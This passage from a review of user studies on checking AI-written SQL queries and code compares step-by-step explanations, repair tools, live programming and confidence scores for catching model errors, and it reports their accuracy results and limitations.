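So the editable written steps were enough to achieve most of SQLucid's accuracy. In the study by Rai and colleagues, by contrast, students who saw step-by-step explanations accepted more answers without judging them any better, but they could only accept or reject an answer and spent about 36 seconds on each one. SQLucid's users asked the questions in their own words, spent about a minute and a half per completed task, and could test a suspicion by changing a step and looking at the new result.

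Plain-English explanations can also hide errors. One of SQLucid's developers tried 100 tasks and got 89 right, and some of the failures came from misreading the data. In a task about French citizens, for example, the query looked for the citizenship "French", but the database stored it as "France". A step that says "keep the records where the citizenship is French" sounds correct even though the query is wrong.

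### Why three repair tools made no difference

Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair*, got a much less encouraging result. They gave 26 people wrong queries that three text-to-SQL models had written for Spider questions. Each query came with one of four randomly assigned kinds of help: plain SQL editing, DIY, MISP or SQLVis, which draws the query as a diagram of tables and columns. Nine participants were new to SQL, ten had some knowledge and seven were experienced.

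| Help | Wrong queries fixed | Average time when fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the SQL directly | 55% | 110 seconds |
| DIY | 56% | 111 seconds |
| SQLVis | 60% | 116 seconds |
| MISP | 53% | 129 seconds |

The differences in accuracy (p = 0.82) and time (p = 0.52) were not significant. On easy queries, direct editing was the fastest, at 32 seconds compared with 56 to 96 seconds for the tools.

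Ning and colleagues think the main reason is that their queries were much harder than those in earlier tests of the tools. The interviews also point to problems with repair. Most participants thought DIY helped them find the wrong part of a query, but half said it didn't help them fix it, because its menus could only replace one item with another. Participants also had little help checking their own changes. MISP sometimes broke a different part of the query. When one participant asked it to change a column in one place, it changed another column too.

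The way the team grouped the data may also have hidden a benefit of DIY. If someone ignored the tool and fixed the query by hand, the team counted that attempt as direct editing. Experienced users ignored DIY on nearly half of the queries where they had it, and one said that most errors were visible at first glance. Counting those attempts as direct editing would make direct editing look better than in a strictly random comparison.

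The study also can't show how many errors people missed. If a participant thought a wrong query was fine and moved on without changing it, the team treated it as skipped and removed it from the results. These cases made up less than 10% of the data, but they matter most for overreliance.

This null result is consistent with the results for STEPS and SQLucid, because Ning and colleagues tested the two older tools that STEPS and SQLucid later outperformed. The newer tools were also designed to remove the limits on repair that frustrated participants in that study. But participants in the newer studies couldn't edit the SQL directly, so it's unclear how much the tools would help someone who knows SQL.

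A longer paper, *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023), adds GPT-4 to the analysis of which mistakes models make. It also reports a study with 26 participants and reaches the same conclusion about the tools, but it extends the first paper rather than replicating it.

### From writing queries to checking them

People who know SQL can check a generated query by reading it. Ipeirotis and Zheng tested an assistant that always showed its SQL, and the people who used it were faster but no more accurate than those who wrote their own SQL.

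In think-aloud recordings, the assistant seemed to change when people examined the tables. Those who wrote their own SQL usually explored the tables before they started. The assistant suggested relevant tables and wrote the query, and two of its four users with clear recordings then checked column names mainly after seeing the SQL. With only four such recordings, this describes what some people did rather than measuring an effect. Differences in speed and accuracy nearly cancelled out, and people gave 4.6 correct answers per hour with the assistant and 4.2 without it (p = 0.77).

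An earlier version of this paper reported that the assistant raised accuracy from 50% to 75%. Ipeirotis and Zheng later rebuilt the analysis from the raw data and corrected one of the reference queries. The latest version shows no gain in accuracy.

More than half of the wrong answers in the group using the assistant came from queries that ran normally and returned believable results. One task was to count the authors named Adam. Four of the ten people in that group submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name. It returned 39 instead of 21 because it also counted people such as Abigail Adams and Douglas Adams.

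Those users could read the condition in the SQL but still missed the problem. A list of the 39 names would probably have exposed it in seconds, which is a good reason to show the rows behind a total, even to people who know SQL.

Newer models make fewer mistakes, but Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues report in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* that language models still write queries that run without capturing what the user meant.

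### Watching a program's values

For code, the closest equivalent to intermediate results is live programming, in which the editor continuously shows the values in a running program. Take the earlier `sum_to` function, which should add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. For `sum_to(3)`, a live display would show this:

| Pass through the loop | `i` | `running` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |

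The function then returns 3. A programmer who expected 6 can see that the loop never reached 3, which leads straight to `range(1, n)`.

In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested this with 17 people, mostly students. Eight saw live values beside each line of code. The other nine had to press a button to run the code and add print statements to see intermediate values. In each of two main tasks, everyone got the same five AI suggestions and had ten minutes.

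The first task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the suggestions was correct. Three people without live values submitted a program that handled ties wrongly, without realising it. One of them never ran the code, and the other two ran only one suggestion. One of those two trusted a code comment that incorrectly described ties as resolved alphabetically.

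None of the eight people with live values made this mistake. Five noticed the problem because the display showed two pairs with the same count, and the other three found it by reading the code or writing their own tests.

The second task was to calculate statistics from a table of data about dogs, and two of the five suggestions were correct. Three people without live values ran out of time before working out which suggestions were right. Ferdowsi and colleagues count this as underreliance, or failing to use good output. One participant kept adding print statements and rerunning the code, and eventually forgot which suggestions had looked promising. Again, nobody with live values had this problem.

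All six failures were therefore in the group without live values, but the difference wasn't significant in either task (p = 0.206). With 17 people and three failures per task, the difference couldn't be significant even when all the failures were in one group. The results are encouraging about both overreliance and underreliance, but the study is far too small to settle whether live values reduce either.

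The evidence that live values make checking easier is better. In the data task, people who had them spent a median of 14% of their time in the panel where they read suggestions, compared with 30% for the others (p = 0.02). They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. In the letter-pair task, the difference in reading time wasn't significant, and workload didn't show a similar drop.

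Reading less code is risky, however, because live values show what happens for only one input. The letter-pair bug was visible because the example string contained a tie, and without a tie all the values would have looked right. Someone who trusts the display and skips the code could then miss the bug, which is the same kind of omission error that highlights can cause. Live programming also needs a complete program that runs and suitable inputs, so it's easier to use on a short function than on a change across many files.

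The suggestions in this experiment came from models available in 2023. A non-exhaustive search found no controlled study from 2025 or 2026 that showed some reviewers, but not others, test results or runtime values for AI-written code.

### Nobody has run the direct comparison

None of these experiments included a group that saw a confidence score, so any ranking of the two approaches has to be indirect.

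The closest thing to a comparison involves MISP, which uses the model's uncertainty to decide what to ask. It had the lowest accuracy in all three studies that included it. But MISP doesn't show users how confident the model is, and its low accuracy has other explanations, such as the small number of repairs it allows. Half of the participants in the STEPS study said MISP's way of asking for feedback was inefficient, and one complained of having to keep answering yes-or-no questions.

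Comparing results across studies is also risky. People using SQLucid fixed about 70% of wrong queries, by the rough estimate above, while students who saw only a confidence score and a result caught about half of the wrong answers. The SQLucid users had much more time per question, some of them knew SQL, and they could try out a correction. The students judged a stranger's question from a single result. These differences could explain the whole gap.

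Checkable evidence is still likely to show what is wrong better than a confidence score does. A score of 97% looks the same whether the query covers January or the whole first quarter, while a list of steps or a set of rows changes with the query. Such evidence also gives developers some of the reasons they ask for when a tool marks code as doubtful. However, it takes longer to read than a score, which people can glance at in a second. Working through a query in SQLucid took about a minute and a half.

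### Letting confidence choose what to check

A tool could combine the two approaches by using confidence scores to pick out the queries, steps or lines that most need checking, then showing the evidence for those.

A rough calculation shows the possible benefit. Suppose an assistant writes 100 queries, 20 of them wrong, and a careful check takes a minute and a half per query and fixes 70% of the wrong ones. Checking everything takes two and a half hours and fixes 14 queries. A score with an AUROC of 0.83, about the best of the SQL results described earlier, could flag 15 of the wrong queries and 20 of the right ones. Checking only those 35 takes about 53 minutes and fixes ten or eleven. Checking 35 queries at random would take just as long and fix about five.

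Checking only the flagged queries saves a lot of work, but it lets through three or four errors that a full check would have fixed. Whether that's acceptable depends on what the answers are for. The calculation also assumes that people are as good at checking flagged queries as any others, when they may be better or worse.

The score can come from a different model than the one that wrote the query. *Error Detection for Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing* (2023) describes a model trained on realistic mistakes to spot wrong queries. It spotted them better than the uncertainty measures of all three text-to-SQL models tested. It could be used to choose which queries people should check, but these results don't show that people would catch more errors with it.

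Seven of the 30 people in the main SQLucid study asked for this combination. They wanted a confidence score on each step so that they could focus on the doubtful ones. Tian and colleagues suggest adding such scores but haven't tested them.

Rai and colleagues again provide the closest test with databases. Their step-by-step group saw a score for each step along with the explanation, but the scores for whole queries were too uniformly high to guide checking, and the group saw no intermediate results. Outside programming, the coloured quotations tested by Xu, Zhao and colleagues more fully combined confidence with material for checking, but that study didn't count the errors left in people's work.

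Like highlights, scores on individual steps can't mark what is missing. In the query about the first quarter of 2022, a good score might lead the user to the January step, but the missing year has no step to score. The user would notice the omission only by comparing the whole list with the question or by spotting a row from 2019.
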